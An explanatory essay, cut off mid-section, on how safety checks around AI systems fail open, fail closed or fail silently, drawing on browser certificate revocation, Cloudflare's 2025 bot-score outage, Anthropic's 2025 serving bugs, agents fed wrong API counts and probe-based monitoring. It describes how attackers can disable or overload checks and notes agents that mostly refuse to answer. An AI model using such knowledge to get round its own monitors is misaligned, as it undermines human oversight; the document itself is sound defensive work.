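Common advice is to match the response to the severity of the harm. Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide published by the software company Splunk, recommends failing closed for safety-critical checks, such as removing personal data, and failing open for minor ones, such as adjusting the tone. This is better than using a single setting, but it leaves many questions unanswered.

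In a table of failures, Bhavsar recommends failing closed for safety when a check times out, but failing open, with "aggressive alerting", when a check exceeds its limit of 200 milliseconds. These rules conflict when a safety check is slow, which matters because overloaded services often slow down before they stop answering. The limit is also very short for a hosted model. By default, LiteLLM waits 10 seconds for Prisma AIRS and 30 for Cygnal. Under the second rule, a safety-critical check with a 200-millisecond limit could fail open many times on an ordinary day.

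Someone also has to decide which harms are severe. Bhavsar puts personal data in the group that should fail closed, while Fiddler's check for personal data fails open by default. The operator makes this choice and has a reason to rate harms as minor, because the operator loses business when the application is down, while the harm from a message the check missed usually falls on someone else.

Operators also set severity for a whole check, even though it varies from message to message. TrueFoundry's content moderation, for example, covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in a single check. If the model behind that check is down, the system can't distinguish an insult from instructions for suicide, so it has to apply the same setting to both.

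The advice works least well when several checks share a provider. TrueFoundry's built-in checks for personal data and for prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) both run on Azure. If an operator sets the first to fail closed and the second to fail open, and an Azure fault disables both, the first check blocks every request, so letting the second fail open does nothing for availability. The two checks use separate Azure services and won't always fail together, but the operator cannot count on one working when the other fails.

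The opposite mistake, letting each check fail open because the other is a backup, is more dangerous. Suppose the hospital uses the same provider to check both questions and replies for self-harm, and each check misses 10% of harmful conversations. If the misses are independent, only 1 in 100 harmful conversations gets past both. If just one check fails open, the other still stops 90 of the 100. But when the provider goes down, both checks fail open and all 100 get through.

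The operator should therefore group the checks by provider, assume that a whole group has failed, and decide which requests may go ahead with only the remaining checks. That decision depends on both how severe the harm is and how often it occurs, as the comparison between the hospital and the invoice tool showed.

### When a deterministic fallback is right

A deterministic fallback works well if the model only improves quality. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes Palabrita, a word-guessing phone game in which a small on-device model writes three hints for each word. When the model fails, the game shows fixed hints, such as "It is something people know" and the number of letters. These hints are poor, but they harm nobody, and the game remains playable even if the model never produces a usable answer.

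Palabrita's developer also permanently replaced the model with a fixed word list for one task, choosing the words. In 30–50% of the model's early attempts, the word had the wrong number of letters. Better prompts reduced this to about 10–15%, and the word list eliminated the errors. These figures come from one developer's five-day project, but they show that a deterministic method is sometimes better even when the model is working.

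The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) gives similar advice for search. If a model that searches by meaning fails, the application can fall back to keyword search and tell users that the advanced feature is temporarily offline. That notice is worth copying because it tells users they are getting a weaker service.

For some tasks, a deterministic check is stronger than the model. In the block-stacking experiment that Samani and Atkeson cite, GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. The number rose to 88 after a symbolic validator, a program that tests every step against the puzzle's rules, returned the errors to GPT-4 for correction. The validator approves only plans that follow the rules and reach the goal, whereas GPT-4 as a judge accepted most of the invalid ones. A check like this should run on every plan, even when a model is available, though it covers only what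 its rules describe.

The hospital could handle part of its problem this way, by checking the patient's list of medicines and the drugs named in the reply against a table of known drug interactions. This would catch ibuprofen with a blood thinner if both names were recognisable and the table was up to date. It would miss a reply that wrongly told the patient to stop taking her tablets.

A pattern check that stands in for a model judging meaning is weaker than that model and can let harmful content through. Patterns can be incomplete even for data with a fixed format. Power RAG looks for American social security numbers written with hyphens, so the same nine digits without hyphens get through.

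Such a check can still be useful if the application treats its two results differently. A match is a reason to block, but the absence of a match says very little about whether the message is safe:

```
if pattern_matches(reply):
    verdict = BLOCK
else:
    verdict = NO_VERDICT
```

If the hospital delivered every reply without a match during its six-hour outage, the same 84 harmful replies would reach patients. But the log would now list all 5,964 delivered replies as unchecked, so staff could review them in the morning and contact the patients who had received dangerous advice.

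## Certificate revocation in web browsers: a check that an attacker can switch off

Guardrail libraries and gateways usually lose a check by accident, through an outage, an expired key or a typo. Certificate revocation checks in web browsers have long had a similar weakness, but the attacker they are meant to stop can often cause the failure. Browser makers have spent more than a decade looking for a replacement that doesn't need a live answer from an outside server.

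### What the browser asks

When a patient opens the hospital's website, her browser has to check that the site is the hospital's and not an impostor's. The site sends a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a public key. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. The site then proves that it holds the matching private key.

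A certificate can become unsafe before it expires. A thief who copies the private key can pose as the hospital until the expiry date, so the CA needs a way to revoke the certificate (declare it invalid early). CAs also revoke certificates they issued by mistake. In April 2014, many sites replaced their certificates at once because Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, might have exposed their private keys.

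Revocation doesn't change the certificate itself, so the thief's copy looks as valid as before, and the browser has to learn about the revocation separately. CAs publish lists of revoked serial numbers, but these are slow to download while a page is loading. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the browser ask about a single certificate:

1. The browser reads the address of the CA's status server from the certificate.
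2. It sends the certificate's serial number to that server.
3. The server returns a signed answer, "good", "revoked" or "unknown", which typically stays valid for a few days.
4. The browser continues if the answer is "good" and refuses the connection if it is "revoked".

If a revocation check gets no answer, the browser can accept the certificate (soft-fail, a form of failing open) or reject it (hard-fail, a form of failing closed). Most browsers used soft-fail.

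Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, tested the effect for his 2011 blog post *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet). He ran the browsers' traffic through a program that answered every certificate status request with an error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari gave no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 on Windows only removed the special marking for sites with a more strictly vetted certificate, and Langley didn't notice the change until a reader told him. Chrome 12 on Windows showed a warning icon, but it also used that icon for pages that mix encrypted and unencrypted content, and he expected many people to ignore it.

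### Langley's argument

To use a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the traffic between the patient and the hospital's site. According to *No, don't enable revocation checking* (Langley, 2014), such an attacker is usually near the user, for example running a fake Wi-Fi network, or is a government that controls the cables into a country. Either can also block the status request. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (Langley, 2012) compares soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because a browser that gets no answer accepts the revoked certificate.

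An attacker close to the hospital's servers may be unable to block the patient's status request, because it may take a different route. In 2011 Langley thought revocation would work in this case, but by 2014 he doubted it for two reasons. The attacker can present a "good" answer saved from before the revocation, because such answers remain valid for days. And anyone who controls a site's traffic can probably get a CA to issue a new certificate, since CAs often verify ownership through the site itself.

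The security software company GRC disagrees. Its *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* points out that not every attacker can block the check, so soft-fail still stops some attacks. Langley accepts this for signed programs and documents. Someone who emails a malicious program doesn't normally control the recipient's network, so a status check makes the attack harder even if it fails open.

The disagreement is therefore about how many attackers can block the check. Let *b* be the share of attacks in which the attacker can block it, and *q* the share of checks that fail by accident. A soft-fail check stops a fraction (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*) of the attacks that use revoked certificates. If 1% of checks fail by accident and no attacker can block them, it stops 99% of these attacks. If attackers can block the check in 90% of attacks, a figure chosen for illustration, it stops only 9.9%. The measured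 failure rate would stay close to 1% in both cases, because attacks are a tiny share of all connections.

An operator who estimates lost protection from the outage rate assumes that outages and attacks are unrelated, so the estimate is too low when someone gains from an outage. In the hospital's six-hour example, for instance, the share of harmful replies stayed at 2% while the provider was down. Attackers can overload model-based checks too, so the share could be much higher while the check is down.

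### Why browsers didn't switch to hard-fail

With hard-fail, blocking the status request would no longer help the attacker, but every site would depend on its CA's status server staying online. Langley imagined a large CA spending six hours rebuilding a corrupted database, during which much of the encrypted web would be unavailable.

Browsers sometimes can't reach a server even when it is working. Hotel Wi-Fi often has an encrypted login page but blocks all other traffic until the guest has logged in. A hard-fail browser couldn't check the login page's certificate, so the guest would never get online. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* adds that false warnings teach users to click through real ones.

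Status servers did fail, sometimes together. *Incorporating OCSP Must-Staple into certificates* (2019), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes a two-hour failure of a server run by the CA Comodo, observed from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul. Another 14 status servers, which looked like separate services, failed at the same time from a common cause. Eight had names that pointed to the Comodo server, and six shared its network address.

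Hard-fail would also encourage a different attack, meant to block access to websites rather than get past the check. Langley argues that anyone who wanted to take down many websites would only need to take down the status service they shared. CAs would have to pay for extra defences, which he doubted they could afford.

The choice between soft-fail and hard-fail also affects how long the browser waits for a reply. According to Mozilla's *CA/History of Revocation Checking*, Firefox cut its timeout for ordinary certificates from 10 seconds to 3 under soft-fail but kept it at 10 under hard-fail. This is sensible, because giving up early under hard-fail blocks a legitimate site, while a long wait under soft-fail delays the page and may still end without an answer.

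Chrome stopped making most live revocation checks. Langley put the median time for a successful check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second, a long delay for a check that an attacker could block. Microsoft's *Enable online OCSP/CRL checks* says that Edge leaves them off by default because they provide no significant security benefit.

### Letting the site deliver the proof

The hospital's server can fetch the signed "good" answer from the CA and attach it to the certificate, which is called stapling. This saves the browser a request and keeps the CA from learning which sites the patient visits. The signed answer stays valid for days, so the server can keep using it through a short outage at the CA.

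Stapling alone doesn't stop a thief with a revoked certificate. He can leave out the proof, and a soft-fail browser then either accepts the certificate or tries a live check, which he can block. Must-Staple prevents this with a marker in the certificate that requires the browser to refuse the connection unless a proof is attached. This is a form of hard-fail, but it can survive a six-hour outage if the server already has a proof that is valid for days.

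Yet Must-Staple failed in practice. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, by Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, says that browsers never widely supported it and that popular web servers still handled stapling in ways that risked serious downtime. For example, a server could discard an old proof before it had a new one, which would take the site down even though its certificate was good.

### Sending the answers in advance

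Google instead introduced CRLSets, lists of revoked certificates that Chrome downloads through its regular updates. Langley notes that an attacker can still block the updates, but has to do so continuously from the moment of revocation, whereas a live check only needs to be blocked during the attack. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* likewise notes that any revocation list the browser downloaded earlier on a trusted network still works on a hostile one, provided the list already included the revocation.

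CRLSets are incomplete. Mozilla's *CRLite* counts about 35,000 revocations in a recent CRLSet, or about 1% of the four million that exist. Google hoped that CAs would separate urgent revocations from administrative ones, but Langley's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) says that this mostly didn't happen. Selecting the important ones is difficult because roughly half of all revocations have no stated reason.

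Langley also estimated the size of a complete list of revocations. He found 4.2 million, which would take 39 MB, and allowed for growth to about 35 million, or 300 MB, within five years. He questioned whether that was a good use of users' bandwidth and storage, especially on phones.

Mozilla's CRLite now checks for revoked certificates with far less data. Firefox downloads a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between, an average of 300 kB a day. One reason is that Mozilla's total of revoked certificates is still close to Langley's 2014 count, and the other is better compression. CRLite stores the revoked set in a filter, a compact table that sometimes matches a certificate that hasn't been revoked. Public logs list the certificates that CAs have issued, so Mozilla can find these false matches beforehand and add a second table that corrects them.

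The local check is also faster. Mozilla found that the median time to set up an encrypted connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds as the share of checks using CRLite rose from zero to 80%.

### The end of OCSP and the gaps that remain

Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Let's Encrypt closed it mainly for privacy, because the CA could see from each request which site a person at a particular network address was visiting. Google's CA, Google Trust Services, planned a similar change but postponed it to 1 May 2026 after some customers asked for more time (Google Trust Services, 2025, *October 2025*).

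From May 2025, new Let's Encrypt certificates contained no OCSP address, so a browser that relied on OCSP could not check whether they had been revoked. One user reported on Mozilla's bug tracker that Firefox was accepting revoked Let's Encrypt certificates on desktop and Android. Counting failed OCSP requests would not have revealed the problem, because the browser had no address to send them to.

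Mozilla says it enabled CRLite for all desktop users from Firefox 137 and planned to stop using OCSP for ordinary certificates in version 142. A later entry on Mozilla's bug tracker describes the rollout to Android. Chrome still relies on CRLSets and doesn't generally make online checks, according to The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets*. The evidence on Safari is mixed. One developer found that it accepted a revoked test certificate (*Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs*), while another reported that it detected one on the same test site (*Certificate revocation check with SecPolicyCreateRevocation/SecTrustEvaluateWithError does not work*).

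In an April 2026 test for APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), Geoff Huston obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoked it within hours and confirmed that it was on the CA's revocation list. Two days later, Firefox, Chrome and Safari still accepted it. Chrome's result is unsurprising because CRLSets cover so few revocations, but Firefox's is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's claim that CRLite includes all of them. The certificate was very new, so Firefox's local data may not have covered it yet. Huston did not establish the cause, and one certificate can't show how often this happens.

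A local copy can therefore also leave a browser unable to tell whether a certificate has been revoked. The open-source project upki brings CRLite's data to Linux programs outside browsers. According to *Try the `upki` preview for Ubuntu* (2026), one upki component has configurable rules for missing data and for certificates that the data doesn't cover. This lets an operator choose what happens when the copy is out of date.

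Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage when revocation fails. Langley proposed certificates that last only a few days. A CA could then "revoke" a certificate by not renewing it, and a six-hour outage at the CA would hardly matter. Let's Encrypt is cutting its certificate lifetime from 90 days to 45. Huston doubts that shorter lifetimes help much, because an attacker can do the damage within minutes or hours.

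### What a local copy of a model would cost

CRLite fits into a few megabytes because CAs know which certificates exist, so Mozilla can work out every answer beforehand. The hospital can't list every reply its main model might write, so to check new replies without a provider, it would need its own copy of the auxiliary model.

At two bytes per parameter, a small classifier with one billion parameters takes up 2 GB, 500 times the size of CRLite's snapshot. A guard model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, and a general model with 400 billion takes up 800 GB. The larger models also need specialised chips to answer quickly.

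Suppose the hospital can rent a suitable chip with 80 GB of memory for $2 an hour. The 8-billion-parameter model fits on one chip, which costs $1,440 for a 720-hour month, or $2,880 with a spare. With the spare, each of the assistant's 720,000 monthly replies costs 0.4 cents. With a tenth of the traffic, each would cost 4 cents, since the chips cost the same when idle. The 400-billion-parameter model needs at least ten chips just to hold it, which would cost at least $14,400 a month without a spare. These prices are assumptions, and they leave out the cost of engineers to update the model and repair the system at night.

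Even with enough money, the hospital may be unable to run the same model itself, because many providers don't let customers download their models. It would then have to run a different model, which makes different mistakes. The replacement may be no worse, since Meta's small classifier caught more of the harmful medical questions than OpenAI's hosted model did. The hospital would have to test the replacement on the hospital's own questions and replies before relying on it.

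The hospital can do something closer to stapling for text that never changes. It can check its standard answers and leaflets once, store the verdicts and deliver the approved ones even when the provider is down. It would still need a way to choose the right passage, because a leaflet that is safe for most patients can be dangerous for one who takes blood thinners.

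## Cloudflare and Anthropic in 2025: faults that looked like normal answers

A browser that gets no answer about a certificate can detect that the check failed. In 2025, faults at Cloudflare and Anthropic were harder to detect because they produced responses in the usual format with the wrong content.

### One file and two proxies

Cloudflare gives each request that crosses its network a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or a program sent it. A machine-learning model calculates the score from about 60 traits of the request, called features. Every few minutes, Cloudflare regenerates the file that lists these features and sends it to all its machines so the model can keep up with new bots.

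Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains how this file broke the model:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the list of features.
2. The query that fetches the list did not specify which set of tables to read. With the new permissions it also found the underlying tables, so the file filled up with duplicates.
3. The file now held more than 200 features, the limit set by the bot module so that it can reserve memory in advance.
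4. The module raised an error on the machines that received the file.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy (the software that handles each request) to a new one, and the fault affected both. The new proxy had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page. The old proxy kept handling requests without returning an error, but it gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

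The crashes were easy to see from outside. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service, recorded HTTP 500 errors from many sites behind Cloudflare within minutes. Cloudflare's automated tests first detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors in its timeline.

Finding the cause took about two hours. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time, and some engineers suspected an attack. Engineers eventually restored an older file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

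At 13:05, while still investigating, the engineers had switched two services, one for storage and one for logins, to the old proxy. This reduced errors, but the old proxy couldn't calculate bot scores either, so the lower error rate didn't mean that the bot check was working again.

Cloudflare's email product also kept delivering email after it lost access to a source of reputation data on network addresses, but its spam detection became less accurate. Prince reports no critical effect on customers.

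### What a score of zero did to customers' rules

According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, real scores run from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person), and scores from 2 to 29 mean "likely automated". A score of 0 means the model did not evaluate the request, and Cloudflare warns that it doesn't indicate a safe or human visitor.

Zero is therefore a value for no verdict, which the two topic fields in Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps lack. But it is also a number, and a customer's rule may compare it with other numbers:

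```
if bot_score < 30:
    block
```

A rule that blocks scores below 30 blocks everyone when every score is zero. Prince says customers with rules to block bots would have seen large numbers of false positives, while those whose rules didn't use the score saw no effect.

A small change to the rule reverses the result:

```
if bot_score >= 1 and bot_score < 30:
    block
```

This version blocks nobody when every score is zero, so all bots get through. Prince does not mention any customer with such a rule. If any customers had one, their failure was worse, because there were no blocked visitors to complain about it.

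A customer can avoid both outcomes by testing for zero first and treating it as NO_VERDICT. A few zeros are normal, since Cloudflare also gives that score to requests that another feature redirects before the model runs. An alarm should therefore depend on the share of zeros, which would have jumped to 100% on the old proxy on 18 November.

Cloudflare has since begun to validate its own configuration files as strictly as data from users, which could stop an oversized file before it reaches the proxies. It is also adding switches that turn off a feature across the network and reviewing how every proxy module handles errors.

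### Anthropic's three bugs

At Cloudflare, the crashes alerted engineers to a fault that also had a silent side. Anthropic had no such help with three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

| Bug | Effect | Models | Started | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Short requests went to servers configured for very long texts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, with rollout until 18 September |
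| Output corruption | Servers picked words or characters that didn't belong | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Servers sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the peak hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. On Amazon Bedrock, which also offers Claude, the error affected at most 0.18% of requests.

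A faulty setting on servers that use Google's AI chips caused the output corruption. A reply to an English question might include a Thai word, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests this bug or the compiler bug affected.

The compiler bug affected how Anthropic's servers chose each token (a word or part of one). A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and chooses among the likely ones, which the servers found by an approximate method to save time. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the servers occasionally lost the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault already present in the approximate method. The method returned completely wrong results in some configurations, and the same prompt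 could work once and fail the next time.

These bugs hit models that serve users, and Anthropic does not report any effect on safety checks. But they could do more harm in a check. Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It can do that in a long reply, but a one-word verdict has no later text in which to correct a mistake. If an auxiliary model assigns 97% probability to "block" and 3% to "allow", and the server drops the most probable token, the verdict is "allow".

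### Why it took weeks to notice

Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its benchmarks didn't show the problems users described, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change, which looked routine.

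Averages are a poor way to find a fault like this. Suppose the fictional hospital and many other customers had used Sonnet 4 for their output checks, and the catch rate was 90% on normal servers and an assumed 60% on wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests on wrong servers, the average catch rate would be 89.8%, falling to 85.2% in the worst hour. But because of the sticky routing, one unlucky customer's catch rate could stay close to 60% for much longer.

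The status page also gave too early an end date for the problem. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the page's dates for the routing error as 5 August to 4 September. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced mitigations for every cause and no ongoing issues. Yet according to the post-mortem, the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or all of Bedrock until 18 September. A customer who relied on the status page to choose which old verdicts to recheck could have stopped two weeks too early.

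Anthropic now has evaluations that better distinguish working versions of a model from broken ones, and it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

The problem persisted. The newsletter techtrenches.dev reports that an April 2026 post-mortem on the software around the model in Claude Code again said that neither internal use nor evaluations had initially reproduced the fault.

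### Agents that receive wrong numbers

A model that is working properly can also get wrong data from another service. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports tests of 15 public research services using requests that contained plausible mistakes. Eleven of them responded to at least one such request with a normal-looking answer to a different question. One chemistry database ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count 691 times too large.

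The same paper includes an experiment on how agents handle such answers, comparing several ways of responding to a fault that raises no error. The agents tested use data rather than check safety, so the experiment's percentages don't apply to guard models.

Each agent had to count how many of 400 records in a catalogue met two or three conditions, such as passing quality control and coming from a tumour. The catalogue returned only the count, so the agent couldn't inspect the records. In faulted runs, it returned status 200 with a count produced by one of six faults, such as ignoring a condition or treating "and" as "or". The fault repeated on every call, so asking again didn't help. For each method, every model ran the 36 tasks twice under each fault and twice without one, for a total of 432 faulted runs and 72 clean ones.

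The main method, SilentGuard, relies on a check that works without knowing the right answer. Suppose 300 samples passed quality control, 120 from tumours and 180 from elsewhere. The tumour and non-tumour counts must add up to the total. If the catalogue ignores the tumour condition, it returns 300 for all three queries, so the two counts add up to 600 instead of 300.

The paper tried six methods on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna:

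| Method | Wrong in faulted runs: Sol | Terra | Luna | Correct in clean runs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| The agent runs the check itself | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 20.4% |
| Software runs the check and warns the agent | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% | 71.8% |
| The same, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| Software accepts only checked counts but leaves failed ones visible | 31.5% | 34.0% | 36.1% | 92.6% |
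| Software withholds failed counts (SilentGuard) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 98.1% |

Agents that ran the check themselves gave wrong counts in only 4.5% of faulted runs on average. But they were right in only 20.4% of clean runs, probably because they mostly refused to give a number. Similarly, a safety check that blocks almost everything would look good in a test that used only harmful messages.

A warning worked for Sol but much less well for the other two. Withholding the number worked for all three, because the software around the model made the decision. For the same reason, the hospital's application should enforce a block itself rather than pass it to the main model as advice.

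SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by giving no answer. On seven openly available models, it left the count undetermined in 95.8% of faulted runs. On six further kinds of fault, which the researchers wrote after they finished the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some of those faults also satisfied the addition rule. The GPT-5.6 runs used the internal platform of Genentech, a drug company whose policy forbids releasing the logs, so outsiders can't recount the results.

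The researchers also had a second model judge the results, again on the seven open models. Having the software block whatever the judge rejected helped very little, and 70.8% of answers were still wrong. This fell to 6.1% when the judge could also see the results of the addition check.

### An empty answer and an underrated alarm

A single missing setting can also cause a silent failure, even without an outside provider. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that runs Google's Gemma 4 26B on a local machine to rank possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Unless a request includes `think=false`, the server puts the model's reasoning in one field and leaves the answer field empty. Chen found this early in development and now includes the setting in every call.

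A safety check could easily treat an empty answer as a pass, because a program that searches the text for "unsafe" won't find it. The stricter rule from the guardrail libraries accepts only an exact "safe" as permission, so it returns NO_VERDICT for an empty answer.

Fallbacks can hide such a fault. Chen's system also writes a summary for the clinician, and replaces it with a fixed template if it cites anything that isn't in the system's record of the case. This happened for 75.1% of 1,122 patients. If the model stopped answering, every patient would get the template, but a clinician who already saw it three times out of four might not notice. A run of missing verdicts from the step that verifies the top diagnosis would be easier to notice, if someone counted them, because that step returned a verdict for 1,108 of the 1,122 patients.

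The opposite case is an answer that is complete and readable but plays down a danger. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) studies a monitoring system for simulated jet engines. A small, fast model calculates an anomaly score from the sensors, and the system calls an LLM for a diagnosis when the risk looks high enough. In 20 of 1,600 diagnoses, the LLM rated the severity low or medium although the anomaly score was above 2.0, Wang's threshold for an elevated score.

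Those 20 are only 1.25% of the diagnoses, but they are the ones that could hide a failing part. The true number may be higher, because Wang also counts 99 "severity mismatches" under almost the same definition. Checking the format of the answers would probably not have helped, because the program could read every answer from both LLMs in a comparison of the two.

Wang proposes a numerical cross-check that automatically escalates a case if the score is above 2.0 and the LLM reports low severity. The rule should also cover medium severity, or it will miss some of the 20.

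### Probes with known verdicts

An alarm that counts errors would miss most of these faults. The hospital can look for them with synthetic probes, which are test inputs with known correct verdicts. A pharmacist could write a few hundred replies, some harmful and some harmless, and record the right verdict for each. A small program then sends them through the output check on a schedule and compares the check's verdicts with the recorded ones. The harmless replies reveal a check that blocks everything.

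The probes have to take the same path as patients' replies, with the same code, settings and access key. If the probe program sets `think=false` and the live application doesn't, every probe will pass while every real check comes back empty. With sticky routing, probes that share one connection may keep reaching a healthy server, so the hospital should send probes from all its application servers and open new connections regularly.

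The timing of tests also matters. Cloudflare's network alternated between good and bad files, so a single test every hour could have landed in a good interval each time. Running one test every two minutes gives a better picture than running 30 together on the hour.

LiveNerf, a public project described on techtrenches.dev, works similarly. It puts the same 78 hard questions to Claude Opus 5.5 every day and runs a control model alongside. If both models get worse on the same day, the fault may be in the test. LiveNerf's developer flags eight apparently wrong answers in the key and 30 ambiguous questions, and recalculates the result without them. The hospital's pharmacist should expect to make similar mistakes.

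LiveNerf also fixes how much effort the model spends on each question, so it would miss a change in Claude Code's default effort. Such a change started one real drop in quality in March 2026.

### How many probes it takes

Suppose the hospital's check normally catches 90% of harmful replies, and a fault reduces this to 60%. The chance of missing a harmful probe, *m*, then rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least *k* misses among *n* probes is

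P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *m*^*i* · (1 − *m*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* probes from *n*. The hospital calculates P with *m* = 0.1 to find how often a healthy check would cause a false alarm, and with *m* = 0.4 to find how often it would detect the fault. The thresholds below keep false alarms at about 1% of batches:

| Harmful probes per batch | Raise an alarm at | False alarms | Chance of detecting the fall to 60% |
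|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 misses | 1.3% | 62% |
| 20 | 6 misses | 1.1% | 87% |
| 30 | 8 misses | 0.8% | 96% |
| 50 | 11 misses | 0.9% | 99.8% |

Thirty probes are enough for most purposes. A healthy check misses three of them on average and a degraded one misses 12, so a threshold of eight separates the two well. Running one batch an hour adds 3% to the 1,000 replies the hospital already checks in that time.

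A false alarm rate of 0.8% still means about one false alarm every five days. The hospital can reduce this by immediately sending a second batch and paging the engineer on duty only if both fail. False alarms then fall to about one every two years, and the chance that both batches detect a real fault is still 91%.

A complete failure is much quicker to detect. With one harmful probe every two minutes, five misses in a row would show within ten minutes that the check was allowing everything. A healthy check would miss five in a row by chance about once in five months.

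These figures assume that the hospital uses fresh probes each time. If it repeats a fixed set, a healthy model will tend to miss the same few, so the misses aren't independent. The hospital can then compare each probe's result with its past results, and a sudden miss on a probe that the check has caught 200 times is stronger evidence of a fault than the total number of misses. But a fixed set covers fewer kinds of harm, so the hospital needs to add new probes from time to time.

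Faults that affect only some requests are far harder to detect. In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error, the assumed average catch rate would have fallen from 90% to 85.2%. The hospital would need about 700 probes to have a 95% chance of detecting that drop with a 1% false alarm rate. When the error affected only 0.8% of requests, as it did at first, the hospital would need about 250,000 probes, which would take almost a year at 30 an hour. Probes would not have caught the bug in its early weeks unless the hospital's own requests had kept going to a bad server.

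### Changes in the block rate

The hospital can also count the verdicts its check already gives on real replies. The check normally blocks 18 replies an hour, and at a catch rate of 60% it would block 12. One hour is too short to tell the difference, because a healthy check blocks 12 or fewer in roughly one hour out of eleven by chance. Over six hours, the check would be expected to block 72 replies instead of 108. The drop is clear because the normal variation is only about 10 either way.

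This calculation assumes that the share of harmful replies stays at 2%. But patients ask different questions at night and at weekends, and a new version of the main model may write fewer harmful replies. The hospital should therefore compare each period with the same hours in earlier weeks. Even then, a lower block rate can mean either a weaker check or safer replies. An unusual block rate is a good reason to send an extra batch of probes, because the right verdict for each probe is known in advance.

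The count should include every result, whether allow, block or no verdict. If the check returns scores, the hospital should also monitor their distribution. Every request on Cloudflare's old proxy had the same score. An alarm on the most common score would catch this fault whether the customer's rule blocked everyone or nobody. The block rate would not reveal a fault that made the check miss some harmful replies and block about as many harmless ones.

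### Cross-checks on single verdicts

Probes and block rates show that a check has worsened, but they can't identify which real replies it got wrong. A cross-check can sometimes do this if it uses information that doesn't come from the same model. Wang's anomaly score and the addition rule for counts are two examples.

The hospital's equivalent is its table of drug interactions. If the model allows a reply containing a combination that the table lists as dangerous, the application should hold the reply and record the contradiction. A rise in contradictions would also suggest that the model is getting worse.

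A second model could cover more kinds of harm than the table, but its agreement with the first model isn't strong evidence that they're right. techtrenches.dev cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one dataset, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. It also cites a panel of nine judges from seven model families that was worth only about two independent votes.

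Disagreement between two models is more useful, because at least one of them must be wrong. The newsletter found no published results from using disagreement as a live alarm that included a false-alarm rate. To choose a threshold, the hospital would have to run the second model alongside the first for a few weeks and measure how often they disagree on an ordinary day.

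## Claude Code's auto mode: an action without a verdict is denied

When a failed check lets a wrong reply through, the reader may still notice the mistake, but when the main model acts for itself, a mistaken action takes effect before anyone can catch it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs commands on a developer's computer and sends requests over the network. If the hospital's developer asks it to clear out old test data and it deletes patient records instead, nobody can take the command back.

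In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before most of these actions. In auto mode, an auxiliary model called the classifier reviews them instead. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for new terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, with a few exceptions.

### Which actions need a verdict

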